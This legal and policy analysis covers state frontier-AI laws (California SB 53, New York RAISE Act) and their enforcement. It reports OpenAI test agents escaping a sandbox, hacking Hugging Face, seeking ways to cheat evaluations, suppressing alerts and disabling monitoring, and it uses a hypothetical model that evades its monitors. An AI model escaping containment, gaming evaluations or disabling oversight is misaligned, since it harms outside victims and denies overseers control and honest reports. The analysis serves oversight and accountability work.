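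### The reporting channel and proposed changes

According to Mondaq, the Office hadn't yet released its official reporting system when the Act took effect in January 2026, and its website gave contact details to use in the meantime. The Office has since opened an online portal under its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Developers and members of the public can submit reports through it confidentially, according to the page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* on the Office's website. The page repeats the Act's single sentence on internal-use summaries and gives no guidance on what to include in them. The Office seems to be hiring people who know the subject, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works there.

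Lawmakers don't appear to have amended SB 53's reporting rules in 2026, although they passed separate laws on AI auditors. In September, after the hackings, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), and CalMatters reports that it told state agencies to recommend changes by November 16. The resulting proposals, which CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists, would address several of the gaps:

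- Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days, and would have to report more kinds of incidents.
- Contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection.
- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.
- Independent organizations would test models against standards set by the state.

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that this testing would cover training and development as well as deployment, so it could include unreleased models. The testers would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The Legislature, which returns to Sacramento on December 7, would have to act before any of this became binding.

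### The example company under SB 53

The example company is a large frontier developer, so it must publish a framework that covers its unreleased model and explains how it handles the risk of a model circumventing oversight. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because no third party uses the model.

Over the six months of internal use, the company would normally have sent the Office two summaries. Suppose both include the sentence saying that internal use poses no material risk, and both omit the monitoring tests. The Office may read the summaries or file them unread. An official can ask whether the company ever tested its monitors, but the company can decline to answer.

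The company doesn't have to report the evasions as a critical safety incident if they happened only in tests designed to provoke them. If the model also deceived its monitors during everyday work, the company would have to decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. It would probably decide that the deception did not, because it has already concluded that the risk isn't material.

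The Attorney General's best claim would be that the summaries were misleading. Frameworks have to address circumvention of oversight, so a summary that omits test results showing such circumvention leaves out something important. The company would reply that nothing in the tests suggested a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Whether that view was reasonable would depend on what its assessors wrote at the time and whether anyone had tried to find out how many evasions the monitors missed. The Attorney General could have a simpler claim if the framework promised, for example, to restrict any model that evades monitoring.

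The Attorney General could bring either claim only after learning of the tests. The engineers who ran them are probably covered employees, because their job was to assess whether the model could subvert the company's monitoring. The Act would protect an engineer who reported the summaries to the Attorney General, but not a contractor who had run the same tests and did the same.

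## California's first year of enforcement

In SB 53's first year, two disputes over OpenAI tested how well anyone can check a developer under California law. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked another company, and in November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, apparently under older, more general laws rather than SB 53.

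### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman called it the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI in effect classified the model as capable enough to help cause significant harm through hacking.

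The framework calls for special safeguards at that level to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so if the allegation is true, OpenAI broke state law.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. That phrase comes from the safety report OpenAI published with the model. The company conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said the report was meant to clarify it. It added that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown long-range autonomy in testing and that OpenAI's internal experts agreed.

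Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model. That seems right, because a company that writes its own rules can easily fix an unclear one beforehand. If courts let developers resolve ambiguities in their own favor at release, developers will have good reason to write ambiguous frameworks.

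The group also doubted that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. Its defense therefore depends on tests it considers imperfect, although this doesn't prove that the model was capable of long-range autonomy.

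SB 53 doesn't specify how to interpret an unclear framework. If Bonta sued OpenAI for not following its framework, a court would have to decide what the framework required. He could also claim that OpenAI misled the public when it said it was complying. OpenAI's argument about ambiguity would probably help it more against the second claim, because the Act excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

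Within days of the release, The Midas Project made its allegation without inside access, by comparing the framework with the safety report and Altman's public statements. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and a report on each new model, so outsiders can repeat this kind of check. But the group couldn't see the detailed results of the autonomy tests, so it couldn't determine whether OpenAI's defense was true. If OpenAI had kept the model for internal use, SB 53 wouldn't have required a public report on it, and the group might never have learned that the model had reached the "high" category.

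Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public finding or penalty appears to have followed, and reporters who covered the November lawsuit didn't list the release of GPT-5.3-Codex among its claims. Nolan wrote that penalties could run into the millions, but SB 53 caps the penalty for each violation at $1 million, so that would require several violations. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law basically requires a company only to choose a safety plan, follow it and be honest about it.

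### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion was a reportable incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

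OpenAI was testing two models at the time and had not released one of them, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. SB 53 applies to unreleased models too, but OpenAI only had to report the attack to the state if it was a critical safety incident. The Act lists four kinds:

- Stolen or altered model weights: this requires a death or bodily injury, and none of the accounts of the attack mentions one.
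- Loss of control: OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but this kind also requires a death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk: the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is on the Act's list of dangerous conduct, but nobody appears to have claimed harm on the scale that the Act requires.
- Deception of the developer: nobody has to get hurt, but the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

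The state's best argument would be that the attack was an incident of deception. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because this test was of the agents' hacking skills and wasn't designed to make them deceive OpenAI. It is less clear whether the agents deceived anyone. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they were looking for information that would let them cheat on the evaluation, and that they worked together through message boards without human involvement. Cheating suggests deception, but an agent can break out of a test environment without trying to mislead the people who run it.

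OpenAI would have some trouble arguing that the attack revealed no increase in catastrophic risk, because it called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). It could still reply that a break-in at one company falls far short of 50 deaths. The case for a duty to report is plausible but uncertain, though OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe.

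A later discovery fits the definition better. Bonta pointed out that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If this happened during ordinary work, the exception for tests wouldn't apply. OpenAI would still have to judge whether the agents had deceived it and whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

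OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on July 21. If SB 53 required a report, the company had to send it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident, so by August 5 at the latest. Press accounts don't mention such a report, but these reports are confidential, so OpenAI may have sent one. The Office's anonymized annual report may not show whether it did.

A month after its announcement, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a "moat" against smaller competitors, but that the protections might be needed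 anyway. His concern would apply mainly if lawmakers extended the new duties to developers below the $500 million revenue threshold.

### The investigation and the subpoena

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of reporting by POLITICO, quotes him saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start." He was also watching whether the AI industry complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, a list that does not include SB 53.

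At the end of September, the California Department of Justice, which Bonta heads, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for information. The department described it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information about the incident and the steps it had taken since, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

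SB 53 gives the Attorney General no subpoena power, and the department didn't name the law Bonta used in its announcement. The usual source of that power is section 11180 of California's Government Code and the sections that follow it, which let the head of a state department investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction. The department head can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony, and can ask a court to enforce the demand if a company refuses. The state doesn't have to prove a violation first, but the questions must be relevant to an inquiry the department may lawfully conduct.

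These powers go well beyond anything in SB 53. On documents and testimony, they are close to the powers in section 705 of the federal Defense Production Act. They would probably let Bonta demand the test results behind an internal-use summary if he suspected the summary was misleading. They don't expressly let his staff run a model.

Bonta might also have had powers that apply only to OpenAI. In 2025 he was one of the officials who cleared the company's restructuring, and he signed a binding agreement with it that required security commitments, including having an internal committee review the safety and security of each model. If OpenAI broke those commitments, the state could presumably try to enforce the agreement. But the department didn't cite the agreement when it announced the subpoena, and reporters didn't list a breach of it among the lawsuit's claims.

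### What California is suing over

Bonta filed the lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. It runs to 31 pages, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the nonprofit and the for-profit company. The state makes two claims, and no court has ruled on either:

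- Unfair competition: California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it let agents access other organizations' systems without permission.
- Public nuisance: this covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users.

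Only the first claim concerns whether OpenAI told the truth. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight of its tests while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. To prove this, the state has to compare the company's public assurances with its internal records, much as an official checking a report under SB 53 would. The state already has a useful admission from OpenAI, which acknowledged after the attack that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

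None of these accounts lists SB 53 among the state's claims. The state could still use it indirectly, because a violation of another law, including SB 53, can count as an "unlawful" business practice. Reporters didn't mention whether the complaint makes that argument.

Bonta had good reasons to prefer the general laws to SB 53. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could have argued that its assurances about test environments had nothing to do with risks on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold, and it lets a court order a company to change its conduct, which SB 53 does not. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI develop and test its models safely. The state is also asking for the return of money or property acquired through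 unfair competition and for any profits from the alleged misconduct.

The state is asking for fines of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. Under SB 53, 80 violations could cost up to $80 million. A court could reach a much higher total under the Unfair Competition Law by counting every customer reached by a misleading statement, but the court order and the profits are probably worth more to the state than the fines.

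A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI over the same hack under California's computer-access and unfair competition laws, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). Florida's attorney general also cited the hack in asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so anyone else who sues over a frontier model has to use other laws.

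### More than 80 losses of control

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports the state's claim that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found. An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), a Vietnamese report on the complaint, puts the number of publicly disclosed cases at 27, which, if correct, is roughly a third of those OpenAI reported to Bonta's office.

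Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents." International Business Times UK points out that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. An incident might be, for example, an agent visiting a website it wasn't supposed to and doing no damage.

The state says it still doesn't know the full extent of the problem, and Bonta blames OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations." His office told the Los Angeles Times that the company hadn't answered its detailed questions. The state alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, Bonta's office received almost no internal records, even though it had the power to demand them.

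OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri denied that the company had stonewalled and said it had briefed Bonta's office several times, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). He said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI has published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. On September 16, it promised to disclose such incidents even when it isn't sure they are significant.

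Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have briefed officials often while withholding the records they wanted, and a company facing many lawsuits has reason to be careful with internal documents. Its point about other labs is fair, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed hacking by their own models. But briefings and published reports contain only what the company decided to include. Reuters notes that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

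SB 53 would probably not have revealed most of the 80 cases, because few of them are likely to count as critical safety incidents. OpenAI might have described some of them in its internal-use summaries, but it isn't publicly known whether Bonta's office has those summaries or has compared them with what OpenAI told investigators.

### Checking after an incident

Bonta's office asked OpenAI directly and learned of many more cases than the public knew about. It wasn't enforcing a special AI reporting law, and it didn't need technical access to a model. But almost four months passed between OpenAI's announcement and the lawsuit, and the state said it was still waiting for detailed answers.

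The next information could come from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened." A judge oversees the process and can punish a party that withholds evidence. But Myrow cautions that the public may not learn much if the parties settle before trial.

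Discovery also can't recover records that no longer exist. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to keep its raw test results, and an investigation usually begins long after the tests. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. Such a demand protects only the records that still exist when it arrives, so it is much less useful for incidents nobody outside the company has heard of.

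The Hugging Face attack had a victim outside OpenAI. The example company's model has evaded its monitors but harmed nobody outside the company, so there is no hacked business or public announcement to prompt an investigation. Bonta could demand the company's test logs under the same general powers he used against OpenAI. He would probably do so only if an employee contacted him, or if someone at the Office of Emergency Services read the internal-use summary closely and passed on a concern.

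Even then, the Unfair Competition Law might not apply. California accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers and the public, but the example company made its claim about "no material risk" in a confidential summary that only the state received. The state could challenge any similar claims in the company's advertising or on its website. Without such public claims, Bonta would probably have to rely on SB 53's own ban on misleading statements. That ban covers confidential reports, but he doesn't appear to have used it in court.

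## New York's RAISE Act: three versions and a new office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of California's SB 53, but it also sets up a state office to oversee frontier developers and lets that office write new reporting rules. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The first draft was much stricter. It would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and let the Attorney General read their unredacted safety plans, but the final law includes neither provision.

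### From first draft to final law

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill, which dates from March 5, 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. The Legislature amended it and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on December 19, only after legislative leaders agreed to replace it in the new year. She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

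The table compares three versions of the bill: the New York State Assembly's first print; the Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Hochul signed in December; and the Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced it. In the first two, a developer's safety plan is called a "safety and security protocol."

| | First draft (March 2025) | Signed in December 2025 | Final law (March 2026) |
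|---|---|---|---|
| Unredacted documents | Attorney General can see the protocol and the audit report on request | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division can see the protocol on request, except what federal law protects | No right to see them, but the developer must keep them for five years |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Test records | Developer keeps enough detail for others to repeat the tests | Same | No duty to keep them |
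| False statements | Banned if the developer makes them knowingly | Same | Banned unless made in good faith and reasonable |
| Maximum penalty | 5% of the cost of training computation, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | Attorney General can seek them | Same | Not in the Act |
| Internal use | Counts as deploying the model | Same | Framework must cover it, and the developer sends confidential summaries |

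For unreleased models, the most important change was to the definition of "deploy." In both earlier texts, using a model counted as deploying it, unless the company was training, developing or evaluating it. So before staff used a model for ordinary work, the company needed a protocol, safeguards and test records. It also couldn't use the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from a model acting criminally without human intervention.

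The exception in the December text covered developing "the frontier model" itself and mentioned other frontier models only in connection with evaluating them. Using one model to build its successor would therefore probably have counted as deployment, although a company might have argued that writing research code was part of developing a model and so exempt.

The final law uses California's definition of deploying a model, which is making it available to a third party. The law doesn't forbid a company from using or releasing a dangerous model.

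The final law is stricter about false statements than the earlier texts, which banned only those that a company made knowingly in or about documents the Act required. It adopts California's broader ban, which doesn't require proof of a deliberate lie. This makes false statements easier to punish, although the final law gives the state fewer ways to discover them.

The stricter December text may have been in force for eight days before the replacement postponed everything to 2027. It was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* records it as entering into force on March 19, 2026.

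### When the audit disappeared

The text that Hochul signed contains no audit requirement, but two law firms' accounts of the Act include one. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, a law firm's summary from December 2025, lists an annual independent audit among the Act's requirements. Another firm's alert, Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, also mentions audit obligations.

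The audit clause was in the Assembly's first print and in the New York State Senate's first amended version, S6953-A, but not in the next version, S6953-B, which became the December text. The Senate passed the bill on June 12, 2025, the date of Gounardes (2025), *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. So lawmakers had removed the audit about six months before Hochul signed the bill, and its removal wasn't part of the deal she reached with them in December.

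The mistake in the December summary probably came from mixing two versions of the bill. The summary includes a $5 million threshold for distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. That threshold first appeared in S6953-B, so the firm apparently used the newer text for some points and an older one for the audit.

The removed clause would have required large developers to hire a third party every year to check whether they were complying with the Act. The auditor would have seen whatever unredacted material it needed and signed a report that listed any breaches and assessed the company's internal controls. The company would have had to publish the report with redactions and give the state a fuller copy on request.

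The clause had weaknesses: the company chose the auditor, and the auditor had no express right to run the model. But the company also had a duty to put appropriate safeguards in place, and an auditor could hardly have checked compliance with that duty by reading documents alone. For a model used only by the company's staff, the audit would have been the only regular check by someone outside the company.

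S6953-B also dropped a section protecting whistleblowers, including contractors who worked on risk. A later New York State Senate bill would bring back a yearly outside check, and Illinois has passed a law with its own audit requirement.

### Why Hochul wanted changes

Hochul's main public reason was consistency with California. In her announcement, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* (EIN Presswire), she said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged. She also said she wanted to hold the biggest developers accountable for their safety protocols.

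Consistency with California lets a developer write one framework for both states, and officials can compare findings because they use the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Consistency also explains the new revenue threshold well. It is a weaker reason for dropping the duty to keep test records or the state's right to read an unredacted protocol, because a company could have met both requirements without breaking any California rule. New York also departed from California on other points, such as the deadline for reporting incidents.

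The law firm Wiley, by contrast, in an analysis published on Mondaq, criticized New York for still creating "another unique state standard," in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law.

Of the Act's two sponsors, Gounardes called the outcome "an enormous win," and Bores said New York now had the strongest AI transparency law in the country and that it went beyond SB 53 "in significant ways." Bores has a good case on registration, deadlines and rulemaking, but New York's Act lacks the special protections that California gives whistleblowers. New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, partly makes up for this. It covers former employees and many independent contractors, and it protects people who report a suspected violation of law or a substantial danger to public safety.

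### What developers must file

The final law assigns implementation of the Act to an office within New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. The state has named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Developers have to publish frameworks and transparency reports much like those California requires, and the office receives three kinds of filing.

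**Disclosure statements.** A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement must give the company's names and addresses, its major owners and three contact people, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model changes. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

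Officials can use the statement to identify developers, but the Act doesn't expressly require a company to list its models. The office might be able to ask for such a list, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office." A company could reply that the Act already specifies what the statement must contain.

**Incident reports.** New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which means it can't gain time by postponing a formal decision. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes that this alert doesn't replace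 the report to the office.

Each report must say whether the incident involved internal use. But the Act adopted California's narrow definition of an incident. The December text had a wider definition, which included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI's agents did roughly that in the attack on Hugging Face. The final law leaves it as uncertain as California's does whether such an attack would have to be reported.

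**Internal-use summaries.** Every three months, large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. DFS guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A company can follow another reasonable schedule if the office agrees to it, whereas in California it only has to notify the state of the schedule it has chosen.

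The office may pass these summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General where appropriate. SB 53 doesn't expressly provide for either. But as in California, the office doesn't have to review the summaries, and the RAISE Act doesn't specify what they must contain.

The office will publish an annual report from 2028, with anonymized information about incidents and any recommended changes to the law. Like California, the office may let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, but they would still have to send New York copies.

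### Can the office demand documents or examine a developer?

The Act itself gives the office no power to demand documents, enter premises, question staff or test a model. One of the contacts named in the disclosure statement is responsible for "receiving inquiries" from officials, but the Act doesn't require anyone to answer them.

The office could achieve part of this by writing rules. Under Section 1429, it can adopt regulations to implement the Act and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The examples include providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. The list isn't exhaustive, so a rule could probably require companies to name every frontier model they use internally, or to attach the results of their monitoring tests to each summary.

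A developer might object that the office may only "consider" such requirements, not impose them, but that reading seems weak because an agency doesn't need a law's permission to consider something. A better objection is that the Legislature once gave the state a right to unredacted protocols and then removed it, so the office shouldn't restore it by regulation. A court might accept this argument against a rule giving the office a general right to any document, but the argument would be weaker against a rule that only specified what a summary must contain.

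If such a rule survived, the Attorney General could seek a penalty from a company that omitted the test results, because it would have failed to transmit a compliant document. Officials could then compare a summary with the company's records without first having to suspect a problem.

Section 1429 is a poor basis for examining a developer, because visiting its offices or running its model is neither reporting nor publication. The Department of Financial Services examines banks and insurers under other laws, and the RAISE Act, which is part of the General Business Law, doesn't extend those powers to AI developers. The Department also has general powers to investigate and issue subpoenas, and it could argue that they apply to any law it administers. But they were written mainly for financial firms, and a developer would probably challenge their use in court. The office would most likely need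 a new law to conduct regular examinations.

### Who can punish what

The Attorney General enforces most of the Act. She can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on how serious it is. The penalties apply if the company:

- fails to publish or send a required document, or produces one that doesn't comply
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its framework
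- fails to report a critical safety incident
- breaks its own framework

As in California, smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the Act sets no penalty for breaking them. Private individuals can't sue under the Act. It also doesn't explain what makes a violation "subsequent", so a company that repeated a false claim in several summaries could argue that the higher maximum penalty applies only after a court has punished it once.

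These amounts are much smaller than those in the first draft. If a developer had spent $1 billion on computing power to train its frontier models, the draft would have allowed a penalty of $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. The draft relied on the company's own figure for that cost, which the company would have had to report to the Attorney General every year.

The office can penalize companies only for problems with their disclosure statements. After notice and a hearing, it can charge a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file a statement or to correct false information in it, plus any fees owed. That comes to $365,000 a year, or about ten minutes of revenue for the example company. The Act forbids unregistered companies to operate frontier models in New York, but a rich company could easily afford to ignore the ban and pay the penalty. It might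 worry more about being publicly absent from the list of registered developers.

The Act leaves existing remedies in place, so the Attorney General has other powers too. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets her investigate repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business, issue subpoenas and ask a court to stop the conduct. These powers resemble those that California's Attorney General used against OpenAI. They could make up for much of what the Act lacks, but she would need a reason to start an investigation, and the new office's files may be the most likely place to find one.

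### The office before its first reports

In September 2026, Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). He is Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act (WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*). Department staff with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the Act, and more full-time staff were to follow.

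Gilman was previously general counsel at Theta Lake, a compliance technology company, according to the Ukrainian site Finance.ua. The state budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and staff, but officials hadn't said how large the office would eventually be. A lawyer who knows compliance is a sensible choice for an office that will mostly receive documents. If the office starts demanding test results, it will also need people who can judge the quality of the tests.

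Some of that expertise could come from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which Hochul opened in November. It has $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the center will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the office review companies' frameworks. The Act doesn't give the center any access, so the center can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

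The office opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1 to register. A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that don't register. As of early December, the office appears to have published guidance, but no draft regulations or list of registered developers.

On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Hochul is considering further rules, which could include an AI "kill switch."

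### The federal order against state AI laws

Eight days before Hochul signed the December text, President Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence," directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard." The aim is to spare companies 50 conflicting sets of rules. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Congress would have to pass a law that overrides the state law, which is called preemption, or a court would have to find that the state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. The order points to one possible constitutional argument, that a state is unlawfully forcing companies to speak. That argument would probably be stronger against the published frameworks than against confidential summaries. So far, the order does not seem to have stopped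 either state. California has applied SB 53 since January 2026, and in late November National Law Review was still telling companies to prepare for New York's January deadline.

### The example company in New York

The Act only covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state." An unreleased model isn't deployed, so the Act covers the example company's model only if it was developed or is operating at least partly in New York. Suppose engineers in Manhattan use the model every day while it runs on servers in Texas. The company might claim that the model operates only in Texas. But if some of those engineers helped build it, the company developed it partly in New York and the Act applies anyway. If the company has no staff or servers for this model in New York, the Act probably doesn't cover it, even if the company sells an older model to New Yorkers.

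Assuming the Act applies, the company registers by January 1, publishes its framework and sends its summary for the first quarter by April 30, 2027. The summary repeats that internal use poses no material risk and leaves out the tests in which the model got around its monitors. An official who reads it can call the company's contact person and ask about such tests, but the company can decline to answer. The official can also send the summary to the Attorney General.

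New York's Attorney General would have much the same case as California's. If the company repeated the claim in four quarterly summaries and a court counted each as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $10 million, compared with $4 million in California. But she would first have to learn about the tests, and the final law doesn't require the company to keep the results.

The office could change this with a rule requiring each summary to include the results of all tests of internal oversight. Under the December text, the developer would have had to keep detailed records of the tests that its protocol required, and it might have had to report the evasions within 72 hours as a critical failure of its controls. Under the first draft, an auditor entitled to see the unredacted records would have audited the developer every year.

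## Independent audits: dropped, postponed and added later

Like New York, California considered compulsory audits but didn't adopt them. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required them, in 2024, and lawmakers removed an audit requirement from SB 53 when they narrowed the bill in 2025. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to enact an audit requirement, which applies from 2028.

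### What an auditor could examine

An auditor could try to answer three questions about a frontier developer, and each requires different access:

- Did the company follow its framework? The auditor needs the unredacted framework, dated records of decisions and interviews with the staff who made them.
- Do the company's records support its reports? The auditor needs the raw test results, monitoring logs and internal assessments, including any that the company left out of its reports.
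- Does the model behave as the company reports? The auditor needs the model itself, with the tools and permissions it has in daily use, and enough time to run new tests on it and on the systems that monitor it.

A company can follow its framework and still make a false claim about risk. Suppose the example company's framework promises a test of its monitors every quarter. An auditor confirms that the company ran every test on time and reports full compliance. But the tests showed that the model sometimes evaded the monitors, and the company still told the state that internal use posed no material risk. The auditor would catch this only by comparing the test results with the company's report to the state. If the tests were poor, the auditor would also have to attack the monitors to find out how many evasions the company had missed.

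### The clause in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had earlier proposed starting in 2028.

The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They couldn't have used a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, even internally, except to train or evaluate it. An auditor checking compliance would therefore have had to judge whether the company's safeguards were reasonable, as well as whether it had kept its own promises.

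Two other provisions would have made that easier. A company would have had to write its safety protocol specifically enough for an outsider to readily tell whether it had followed it, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. But the bill didn't expressly let the auditor run the model. It also required companies to keep test records for as long as a model was available for "commercial, public, or foreseeably public use," plus five years, so a company that never released its model might have argued that the duty didn't apply.

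The Attorney General could have read the auditor's full report on request. An auditor who broke the rules intentionally or recklessly would have faced penalties of up to $10 million in total for related violations.

In mid-2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments that added outside assessments to SB 53, the bill that followed the veto. Newsom's expert group had recommended such assessments. Lawmakers removed the requirement before passing the bill. A later committee analysis lists "omitting the requirement for independent audits starting in 2030" among the changes they made to address opposition. New York's Senate had cut the audit clause from its own bill a few months earlier. At the end of 2025, no state required an audit of a frontier developer.

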